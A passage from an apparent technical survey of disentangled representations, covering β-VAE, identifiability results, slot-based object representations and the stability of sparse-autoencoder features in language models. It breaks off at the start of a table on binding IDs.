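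Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations instead of coordinates. Their example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite one, and the hues also form a loop. Together, these changes form a *group*: any two in succession amount to another change in the group, and each can be undone. The group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and hue changes:

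G = Gₓ × Gᵧ × G_c

Let f(w) be the representation of a state w of this world. It is disentangled if:

- every change g in the world has a matching change in the representation, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w);
- the representation divides into subspaces, and each subgroup changes one of them and leaves the rest fixed.

A subspace can have several dimensions. For example, a network could place the horizontal position x on a circle, as (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N) for a grid N squares wide. Each step to the right rotates the pair by the same angle. If the network does the same for vertical position and hue, its six numbers are disentangled in Higgins and colleagues' sense, but not in the sense that requires a single coordinate for each property.

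The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural. Turning an object by 90° about a vertical axis and then about a horizontal one gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order. Rotations about the three axes therefore don't form independent subgroups, so orientation has to occupy a single subspace, although that subspace can be separate from the one for colour.

A weakness of the definition is that it doesn't determine how to split the group. One could also split the horizontal moves and hue changes into "one step right together with one step of hue" and "one step of hue alone". Under that split, a code that contains x and the hue *minus x* is perfectly disentangled. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that mixed splits exist, but assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural. They suggest that an agent could find it by acting and observing what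 stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) goes further and argues that the agent must interact with its environment to learn such a representation.

### Scoring disentanglement

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, known as DCI, for data whose factors are known. A researcher trains a probe to predict each factor and records each coordinate's share of the work. Each factor's shares add up to 1. Here is an invented example with four coordinates and two factors:

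| Coordinate | Importance for colour | Importance for size | Disentanglement | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

*Disentanglement* (D) is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. To score a coordinate, the researcher rescales its row to add up to 1 and subtracts the row's entropy from 1, using the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. Coordinate 2 is equally important for both factors, so it scores 0. D is the weighted average of the coordinates' scores, which is 0.5 here.

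*Completeness* (C) is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate. It is calculated like D, but over columns and with the number of coordinates as the base of the logarithm. Here each factor depends equally on two of the four coordinates, so C = 1 − log₄2 = 0.5. If size depended only on coordinate 3, D would rise to 1 and C to 0.75, because colour would still depend on two coordinates. *Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

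The two definitions of disentanglement give different results for the circular code for the grid. Its D is 1, but its C is 0.61 if both numbers in each pair matter equally. The two-unit layer used earlier to explain probes has an I of 1, because linear probes read colour and shape from it perfectly. Its D and C are both 0, because both probes use both units equally.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connects these scores to identifiability. If D, C and I are all 1 for a linear probe, and there are as many coordinates as factors, the coordinates are the factors, except possibly for their order and signs. The paper also adds a score for *explicitness* (E), which is high when a simple probe does as well as a powerful one. On a dataset with seven factors, compressed codes of 10 and 500 numbers were almost equally informative (I was 0.99 and 1.0), but the longer code was easier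 to use (E was 0.93, against 0.72 for the shorter one). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the same scores to features that interpretability methods find.

All of this requires labels for the factors. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) points out that a coordinate can score perfectly on the labelled factors and still contain information about an unlabelled factor. Do and Tran therefore consider DCI suitable only for artificial data with a complete list of factors.

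### β-VAE: putting a price on information

For several years, the main hope for learning disentangled representations without labels was the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. The code z is a random sample, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, added one number, β, to the quantity that training maximises:

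E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty. It measures how far q, the distribution from which the encoder draws the code for this image, is from a fixed *prior* p, a standard Gaussian in every coordinate. For one coordinate, it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

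If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the coordinate is pure noise. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 gives the decoder a good deal of information about the image, and its penalty is 3.8. The penalty therefore discourages the network from passing information to the decoder, and β sets how strongly. With β = 1 the network is an ordinary VAE.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, argue that limiting how much information a network can encode leads to better organisation, because the network encodes whatever improves reconstruction most. They trained a simplified model, which received the true factors, to redraw the white shapes of dSprites while they slowly raised the limit. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) it reproduced only position. It added scale by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Evidently some factors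 are worth encoding more precisely than others. In a VAE the noise is independent in each coordinate, so to store position more precisely than scale, the network has to give them different coordinates.

This is a hypothesis about why the coordinates line up with the factors, and it depends on the factors being unequal. Horizontal and vertical position received equal shares of the budget in the experiment, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why the coordinates would follow those two axes rather than diagonal ones.

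In a test on pictures of a single blob, an ordinary VAE spread the blob's two position coordinates over four numbers, while a network with β = 150 used two. A high β also blurs reconstructions, because the code omits detail. Burgess and colleagues reduced this problem by gradually raising the information budget during training. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) extends this family of methods with a term that controls both the amount of information and its distribution across coordinates.

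### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Let z₁ be a shape's size and z₂ its brightness, and suppose that both follow independent standard Gaussian distributions. Now rotate the axes by 45°:

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new coordinates also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so they are independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that rotates y back before drawing the picture produces the same pictures, equally often, as a decoder that starts from z, so no number of pictures is enough to tell which pair of coordinates generated them. But y is entangled, because increasing the size by 1 changes both coordinates, raising y₁ by 0.71 and lowering y₂ by 0.71.

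Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many re-codings mix every factor into every coordinate without changing the distribution. Rotation alone would change the distribution of factors spread uniformly between 0 and 1, but one can stretch them into Gaussians, rotate them and squeeze them back. This turns (0.84, 0.5) into approximately (0.76, 0.24) and leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so changing only the first factor changes both coordinates.

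The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of data, but disentanglement may still be possible in practice. A successful method must rely on assumptions about the data and on a network that suits those assumptions.

The same researchers trained more than 12,000 networks to find out whether existing methods had suitable assumptions built in. They combined six VAE variants, including β-VAE, with six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven datasets, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. The networks all had the same small architecture with ten coordinates, and the images were mostly simple, so the comparison is now of historical interest, but it changed what researchers expected from unlabelled data.

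The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting could therefore beat a run with a good one by chance. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs.

Good settings also did not transfer well. The best setting from one set of runs did at least as well as a randomly chosen network 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure, 59.3% of the time on a different dataset, and 54.9% of the time when both the dataset and the measure changed.

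Two other findings undermined the motivation for these methods. The penalties made the noisy samples less correlated, but most methods made the means, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated. And networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a new task. Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their networks were well disentangled, so better ones might still show a benefit. They did not test whether disentanglement helps people understand a network, which a later section discusses. The measures of disentanglement mostly agreed, though how much they agreed varied between datasets, and the longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports systematic differences between the measures.

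### What makes the factors recoverable

*Identifiability* is a guarantee that the data and assumptions together determine the learned variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. To get it, researchers need a fact about the data that is true of size and brightness but not of the mixtures produced by rotating them.

An *auxiliary variable* can supply one. Suppose each picture is labelled with the camera that took it. Size and brightness are independent for both cameras, and every variance is 1 except that of size for the second camera, which is 4. The rotated coordinates are then uncorrelated for the first camera but have a covariance of −1.5 for the second, so a learner that requires independence for each camera can reject them. In 2019, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for VAEs. It requires the factors to be independent once the label is known,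 and their distributions to differ enough between labels. Real factors often violate the first condition. In Do and Tran's example, men tend to have beards and short hair, and knowing which camera took a portrait would not make those properties independent.

Category labels can also help a network recover hidden factors. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) assume that the log-odds between categories are linear in these factors. They prove that a network with enough units, trained to predict the categories, then recovers the relevant factors up to a linear mixture. With too few units, the best encoder is generally non-linear and the guarantee fails. Recovering one factor per unit takes more assumptions. In one version, the factors and activations can't be negative, there are exactly as many units as factors, and training favours small activations.

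A short calculation shows why small activations matter. Suppose two independent factors each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that copies one of them has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that computes their sum divided by √2 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average squared activation is 3. When the variance is fixed, mixing costs more. The cost of the theorem itself is that a researcher would have to know how many factors there are, and nobody knows that for photographs. (Another route uses factors that are rarely active, which is the case for sparse autoencoders, covered in the next section.)

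*Paired data* can also help distinguish the true factors from the rotated code. If two pictures differ only in the object's size, one of the true coordinates changes, but both of the rotated ones do. Training a network to find codes in which few coordinates change within a pair therefore favors the true factors. A renderer can produce such pairs by holding everything else fixed, but they are hard to get from photographs, because two photographs of the same cup usually differ in viewpoint, light and shadow at once.

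Video already contains neighbouring frames, and *temporal* methods use the fact that factors change at different speeds. If the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness, then the mixture y₁ has a correlation of −0.4 with the next frame's y₂. The true factors have no such cross-correlation. Zhou and Klindt note that these methods can recover individual factors, not just mixtures of them. But if two Gaussian factors have the same correlations over time, their rotated versions do too, and the method can't separate them. Another difficulty is that camera movement makes many properties change together.

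In an *intervention*, an experimenter or robot deliberately changes a factor. This breaks correlations found in passive data, such as the one between beards and short hair. But it requires access to the world that produced the data, which a collection of photographs doesn't provide. A physical action may also change more than the intended factor. For example, pushing a cup changes its position but may also turn it and move its shadow.

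One can also assume *sparse dependence*, meaning that each factor affects only a few of the measurements. Suppose one measurement depends only on size and another only on brightness. If the coordinates are rotated so that each mixes size and brightness, both measurements depend on both coordinates, so a search for the fewest dependencies finds the true factors. The assumption is reasonable for the position of a small object but not for lighting, which affects nearly every pixel.

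Finally, researchers can *restrict the decoder*, since the theorem applies only if the decoder is flexible enough to undo any re-coding. If the decoder is linear and at most one of the independent factors is Gaussian, independent component analysis recovers the factors, up to order and scale. For example, two uniform factors fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45°. At the diamond's corners, one coordinate is at an extreme and the other must be zero, so the rotated coordinates aren't independent. However, pictures are not linear functions of size or position, and the guarantee no longer holds if the restriction is wrong for the data.

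Researchers can build these assumptions into datasets of rendered scenes. But they usually don't know the true factors in photographs, so even when a method seems to work, they have trouble checking whether it recovered those factors.

### When are object slots identifiable?

Slots have an identifiability problem of their own. A network could put the colours of two objects in one slot and their shapes in the other, and still rebuild the image perfectly. Jack Brady and colleagues gave conditions in 2023 that exclude such arrangements:

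- each pixel depends on at most one object, and the decoder likewise draws each pixel from at most one slot;
- no object consists of parts that vary independently of each other;
- the slots retain all the information needed to rebuild the image.

Under these conditions, each slot describes exactly one object, though the order of the slots is arbitrary. The pixel condition rules out the slot of colours, because a pixel on a red circle would depend on both slots. The condition on parts stops the network from splitting one object between slots.

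Ordinary scenes break these conditions. A pixel on a window can depend on the glass, a reflection and whatever is behind the glass. Where one object partly hides another, a small movement can change which of the two a pixel at the edge shows. The man in a hat from the discussion of slot networks is also a difficulty, because his hat and coat can vary independently. Slot Attention's decoder makes the slots' masks add up to 1 at each pixel, so changing one slot can affect pixels that mainly belong to another.

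Even when the guarantee holds, it determines only which object a slot describes. The slot can still encode that object's properties in any reversible way, including the 45° rotation of size and brightness. Disentangling the properties therefore requires further assumptions.

### LinSlot: looking for properties inside slots

Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, assume that an object's slot is a sum with one term for each property:

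slot ≈ f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₃(position) + b

where b is a constant vector. If this is right, changing an object from red to blue adds the same vector to its slot whatever its shape or position. This is the linear representation hypothesis applied to single objects.

To test this, the researchers rendered pairs of scenes in which one object changed in one property, and subtracted the object's slot before the change from its slot after. They made the same change to a different object and measured the cosine between the two differences, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. As a baseline, they compared changes in different properties. The slot networks in the table differ mainly in their decoders.

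| Scenes | Slot network | Same change, two objects | Different properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Hard | Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Slots clearly contain property directions that different objects share, although none of these networks was designed to produce them. In the examples that Gandhi and colleagues show, adding such a direction to another object's slot also changed the intended property in the decoded result. They conclude that linearity is inherent to slot attention. That seems too strong, because a cosine of 0.66 is an angle of about 49°, so the change from red to blue still depends a good deal on the object. The directions barely agree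 on MOVi-C, which has realistic objects and backgrounds. The researchers attribute this to slots that split or merge objects.

LinSlot, their own network, uses this structure to divide each slot into *blocks*, each meant to hold one property. It measures the slot along a set of learned directions, and the blocks compete for these measurements much as slots compete for image patches. Each block must be a weighted mixture of learned vectors for values such as "red" or "blue". Training penalises the network if the transformed blocks don't add up to the original slot.

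Gandhi and colleagues also prove that the blocks are identifiable, up to order and a constant shift, once the slots are fixed. They assume that the properties are independent and that each forms a known number of clusters. The number of clusters for one property can't equal the product of the numbers for two others, because that property could then be mistaken for a combination of the two. For example, six textures would be a problem alongside two shapes and three sizes. The theorem also requires the blocks together to have no more dimensions than the slot. The trained networks don't meet this condition, since they use 8 or 16 blocks of 192 dimensions each for a slot of 192, so the proof can't explain their performance.

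On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot beat the earlier slot networks on disentanglement, completeness and object grouping. On CLEVR-Tex, it roughly matched the best of them. Its informativeness score was lower than the best network's on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex.

One of their experiments bears directly on whether it helps to separate objects first. LinSlot normally learns slots alone before it starts to learn blocks. The researchers compared this with learning both from the beginning:

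| Training | D | C | I | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots first, then blocks | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Both from the beginning | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Learning slots first considerably improved the separation of properties. It barely changed how well the final network grouped pixels into objects, so the benefit seems to come from giving the blocks stable slots to learn from. A completeness of 0.73 means that many properties still occupy more than one block.

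There is also a more basic reason to expect slots to help. Because of the binding problem, a coordinate for colour is useful in a scene with several objects only if it belongs to one of them. Each slot ties its coordinates to one object, and because slots share a format, every object in every picture is another example of the same few properties. Separating objects first therefore probably makes separating properties easier. But Gandhi and colleagues didn't compare LinSlot with a method that has no slots, and they tested its blocks only on rendered scenes with two or three objects.

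## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses?

β-VAE and LinSlot try to build separation into a new representation. A researcher who wants to explain an existing language model has to work with the representation that it already has. A *sparse autoencoder* leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many researchers have hoped that these directions are the concepts that the model itself uses.

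### More features than units

The method is a response to superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer of two units encodes three features of a text:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Percent sign | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Legal citation | 0 | −1 |

The three directions are 120° apart. The second unit has an activation of 0.5 for both French text and a percent sign, so a list of what activates it would contain two unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*.

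A later layer can still read each feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.5s. But if French text and a percent sign occur together, the activations add up to (0, 1), and the inner product for each of the two features is only 0.5. If all three features occur together, the activations are (0, 0) and all three inner products are 0. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Layers with hundreds of dimensions have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller.

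### From activations to labelled features

A sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's activation vector and z lists the strength of every feature in the dictionary. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, a direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction ĥ in proportion to the feature's strength. The function σ is usually a ReLU or *TopK*, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With a ReLU, training minimises

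‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

where α sets the price of activity. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active features directly.

In the example, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the reconstruction. French text could be encoded as (1, 0, 0) or (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The penalty is α for the first code and 2.5α for the second, so it selects the first, which has only one active feature.

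The dictionary entries have no names at first. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual way to label them. One language model processes text that strongly activates a feature and writes a description of the feature. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. This test can be too easy. Suppose a feature responds to both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", but the description mentions only Socrates. If the feature is active on 0.01% of words, a random sample may contain neither name, and a judge that always answers "inactive" will be right every time. Zhang and Wang instead have the judge rank three passages with low, medium and high activity.

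A good label also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the feature descriptions could still score highly.

### Many sparse features or a few complete factors

Classical disentanglement methods try to describe data with a short, complete list of factors. For pictures of shapes, these might be size, colour and position, which apply to every picture. A sparse dictionary has thousands of entries, nearly all of them inactive on any given input. A disentangled representation would have a single coordinate for tense, but a sparse dictionary may have separate entries for past and present, and several for different uses of the past.

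Zhou and Klindt relate the two aims formally. Their guarantee of one factor per unit, from the previous section, requires exactly as many units as factors. A second theorem covers models with more hidden variables than units. It assumes that at most k of the variables z are non-zero at once, and that the category labels depend on them only through a smaller set of weighted sums, A\*z. Under these assumptions, if a classifier has at least as many units as there are independent sums, it learns activations whose useful part is Az, where A preserves exactly the same distinctions as A\*.

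Those sums determine z if every set of 2k columns of A\* is linearly independent, which is the condition in the theorem. Two different codes with k active variables each differ in at most 2k places, so this condition ensures that they produce different sums. In the two-unit layer, any two directions are linearly independent, but all three together are not. The guarantee therefore holds for one active feature but not for two. For example, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both produce the activations (0, 1). Requiring nonnegative strengths would rule out the second code here.

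Sparsity is the kind of assumption needed to get around the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data, because rotating a sparse code generally makes it less sparse. But the guarantee that z is the unique sparse solution assumes that the dictionary A is known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn A as well, and even with the right A, its simple encoder may not find z.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

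Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features, though they should learn the same ones if the features were the model's own concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%.

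Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Even in a comparison of nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in no other dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares three kinds of autoencoder with about 60 active features per word. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each feature.

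| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average TopK feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov's team compared only decoder vectors, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. More training did not eliminate unstable features, and their share levelled off near 8%.

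Stable features also contribute more to GPT-2's next-word predictions. The researchers deleted random sets of features and passed the reconstruction back to GPT-2. Deleting unstable features harmed its predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Most of the stable features disappeared with the randomly initialised GPT-2, so measuring stability reveals a difference between the trained and random models that labels can miss.

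Individual unstable features rarely reappear across runs, but together they lie mostly in a region of fewer dimensions, and the region found in one run closely fits the unstable features of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but an individual feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the contents of a plane about equally well, and each run finds one of them.

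This is a good reply to the suspicion that unstable features are noise, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. It also changes what we can say an autoencoder has found, because in such a region the subspace is reproducible but the individual entries within it depend on the run.

### Split, absorbed and duplicated features

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, an effect called *feature splitting*. A second autoencoder can also decompose the entries of the first. Researchers therefore partly decide what counts as one concept when they set the dictionary's size, much as the number of slots determines what counts as one object.

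*Feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, stops a general feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose one entry responds to words that start with L and another to the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". If their directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, two strengths of 1 incur a penalty of 2α. But if the "lion" entry points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same reconstruction alone, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41α. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the "starts with L" entry is inactive on "lion". Someone who relied on that entry's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the first letter.

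Zhang and Wang ranked the features in more than 600 autoencoders by *dominance*, a feature's average share of total activity, because a mistake about a dominant feature distorts more of an explanation. Dominance is very uneven. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 entries, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activity, and in some dictionaries they accounted for more than 30%.

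The judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small and did not appear in two of the seven kinds of autoencoder, but it goes against the expectation that the most active features would be the clearest. The most dominant quarter also contains more near-duplicates, with 1.64 times the average number of links per feature to others with almost the same decoder direction.

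Some duplicates divide a single role by context, which Zhang and Wang call *sharding*. In one Pythia-160M dictionary, one entry responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations where neither entry was active raised the model's score for the same word by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61. Someone who labeled the entries by when they are active would miss that they do nearly the same thing.

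### Can researchers isolate known concepts?

Nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so all these tests lack correct answers to compare against. *From Isolation to Entanglement* provides known answers by generating about 382,000 sentences labelled for four properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them with the DCI-ES measures from the previous section.

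Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high, and completeness was low. Most features responded to one property, but each property was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. Supervised probes identified the properties better than the autoencoders did unless two properties were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe is the better tool.

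The researchers then steered each model by setting the feature that best matched a property to five times its highest normal activity, and measured the effects with probes on the last layer. *Selectivity* is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in the other properties. The table gives the average selectivity over properties, then the best case, for training data in which the properties were nearly uncorrelated. The third autoencoder is trained on differences between paired sentences, data that can make individual factors identifiable.

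| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.36 |
| TopK | 0.84 / 1.01 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Paired differences | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.80 |

Steering increased the intended property. But at a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects combined were more than three times as large as the intended effect, though each one may have been smaller. Each feature changed several properties on its own. Interactions between features don't explain the side effects, because steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

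Properties that separate well on a correlational measure therefore can't necessarily be controlled separately. The study covers four properties in artificial sentences and uses a strong push of five times the normal maximum, so gentler steering of other concepts may be cleaner. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler intervention on Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature wherever it was naturally active. The effects on the model's output rarely pointed in a consistent direction across contexts, even for features tied to facts such as which country a city is in.

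### Could a dictionary be unique, and does it need to be?

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when independent runs must agree, apart from the order and sign of the entries. They first prove that runs can learn the same dictionary and still encode an activation differently. In the two-unit layer, for example, two encoders could use the same three directions, but one could describe (0, 1) as French text plus a percent sign and the other as a negative amount of legal citation.

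Their positive theorem requires accurate reconstruction and a dictionary that roughly preserves the length of codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. The inequality must hold for every code that uses only features active on at least one of two typical inputs. The two-unit layer fails this condition if the two inputs together involve all three features, because the code (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73 and its reconstruction has length 0. The features must also occur in varied combinations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always appear together, because one combined entry can replace both.

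Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK autoencoder. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty that favours the length condition, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that corrects its answer several times. The last change addresses a weakness of the simple encoder in the example, which measures French text and a percent sign at 0.5 each. If a ReLU encoder repeated the calculation, each time adding half of the other features' strengths to offset the interference, it would give 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approach 1.

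They then trained each version several times and measured how much the sets of active features overlapped between runs. The score is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each row adds one change to the version in the row above.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
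| Length penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Multi-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On artificial data, where a true dictionary exists, the full method makes the runs agree almost perfectly. On real networks, its runs agree less than those of the standard autoencoder, even though it reconstructs the activations better. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there is no true dictionary to recover. Agreement between runs wouldn't show that a dictionary is correct either, since all the runs could have the same error. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the most stable autoencoder also had the poorest reconstruction.

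Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. Other results support the claim that dictionaries are useful. Allowing negative strengths raised agreement on Pythia-160M from 0.40 to 0.63, but probes using a few features remained about 91% accurate. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million words or word pieces. With 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference, although only 2.2% of the features in one type of dictionary matched the reference's features by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, compared with 28.9% at 50 million.

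A dictionary that varies between runs can still be used to find a single feature, such as one that detects legal text, because that feature can be tested directly. But showing that a model has no concept of deception requires a complete list of the model's concepts, and an autoencoder that misses many interpretable features found by other runs can't provide one. As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and explained nearly as much variance as the originals.

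### Which feature belongs to which object?

Even a perfect dictionary would not solve the binding problem. If it has entries for red, blue, circle and square, the same four are active for a red circle and a blue square as for a blue circle and a red square, so they don't show which colour belongs to which shape.

Researchers usually apply an autoencoder to each image patch or word separately, so if "red" and "circle" are active on the same patch, they probably describe the same object. But this inference fails when a single vector covers several objects, as with CLIP's image vector or the vector at the last word of a sentence about two people.

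The dictionary could also contain entries for combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". With these two entries, an autoencoder could reconstruct Smolensky's tensor product code for that scene exactly. Such a dictionary preserves which shape is red and which is blue, but it has the same drawbacks as the combination units discussed at the start.

Some computations depend only on which items are paired in the context. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B sequences of random words in which a pattern occurred twice, and the model had to repeat the word that had followed the pattern the first time. They found a handful of features that were reliably active when the model succeeded. Removing features of this kind, which they call *pointer-like*, mostly had scattered effects on the output, as one would expect if the features support copying and the word itself comes from the context.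 A researcher can tell from the active feature that the model is copying, but not which word it is about to copy.

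## Do language models develop variables and rules?

A list of active features doesn't show which feature belongs to which object, but language models can answer questions that depend on this information. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If we ask which city Bob lives in, it should answer "Bangkok" and not "Paris". The model can't have memorised this in training, since another text could pair the same names with other countries. Its activations for this text must therefore record which person goes with which country.

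### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for this record in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open models. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a *binding ID*, and adds it to the vectors of both words:

vector of person k = f(person) + b(k)

vector of country k = f′(country) + b′(k)

Here f and f′ describe the words themselves, k is the number of the pair, and b and b′ are the tag's forms for people and for countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

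To test this, they swapped the tags and left the words unchanged. In a simple example, the tag is a single number, +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The last column gives the measured accuracy of a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights on questions about the first and the second person. An answer counts as correct if it fits the original text.

| Tags | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Predicted answer for Bob | Accuracy |
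|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
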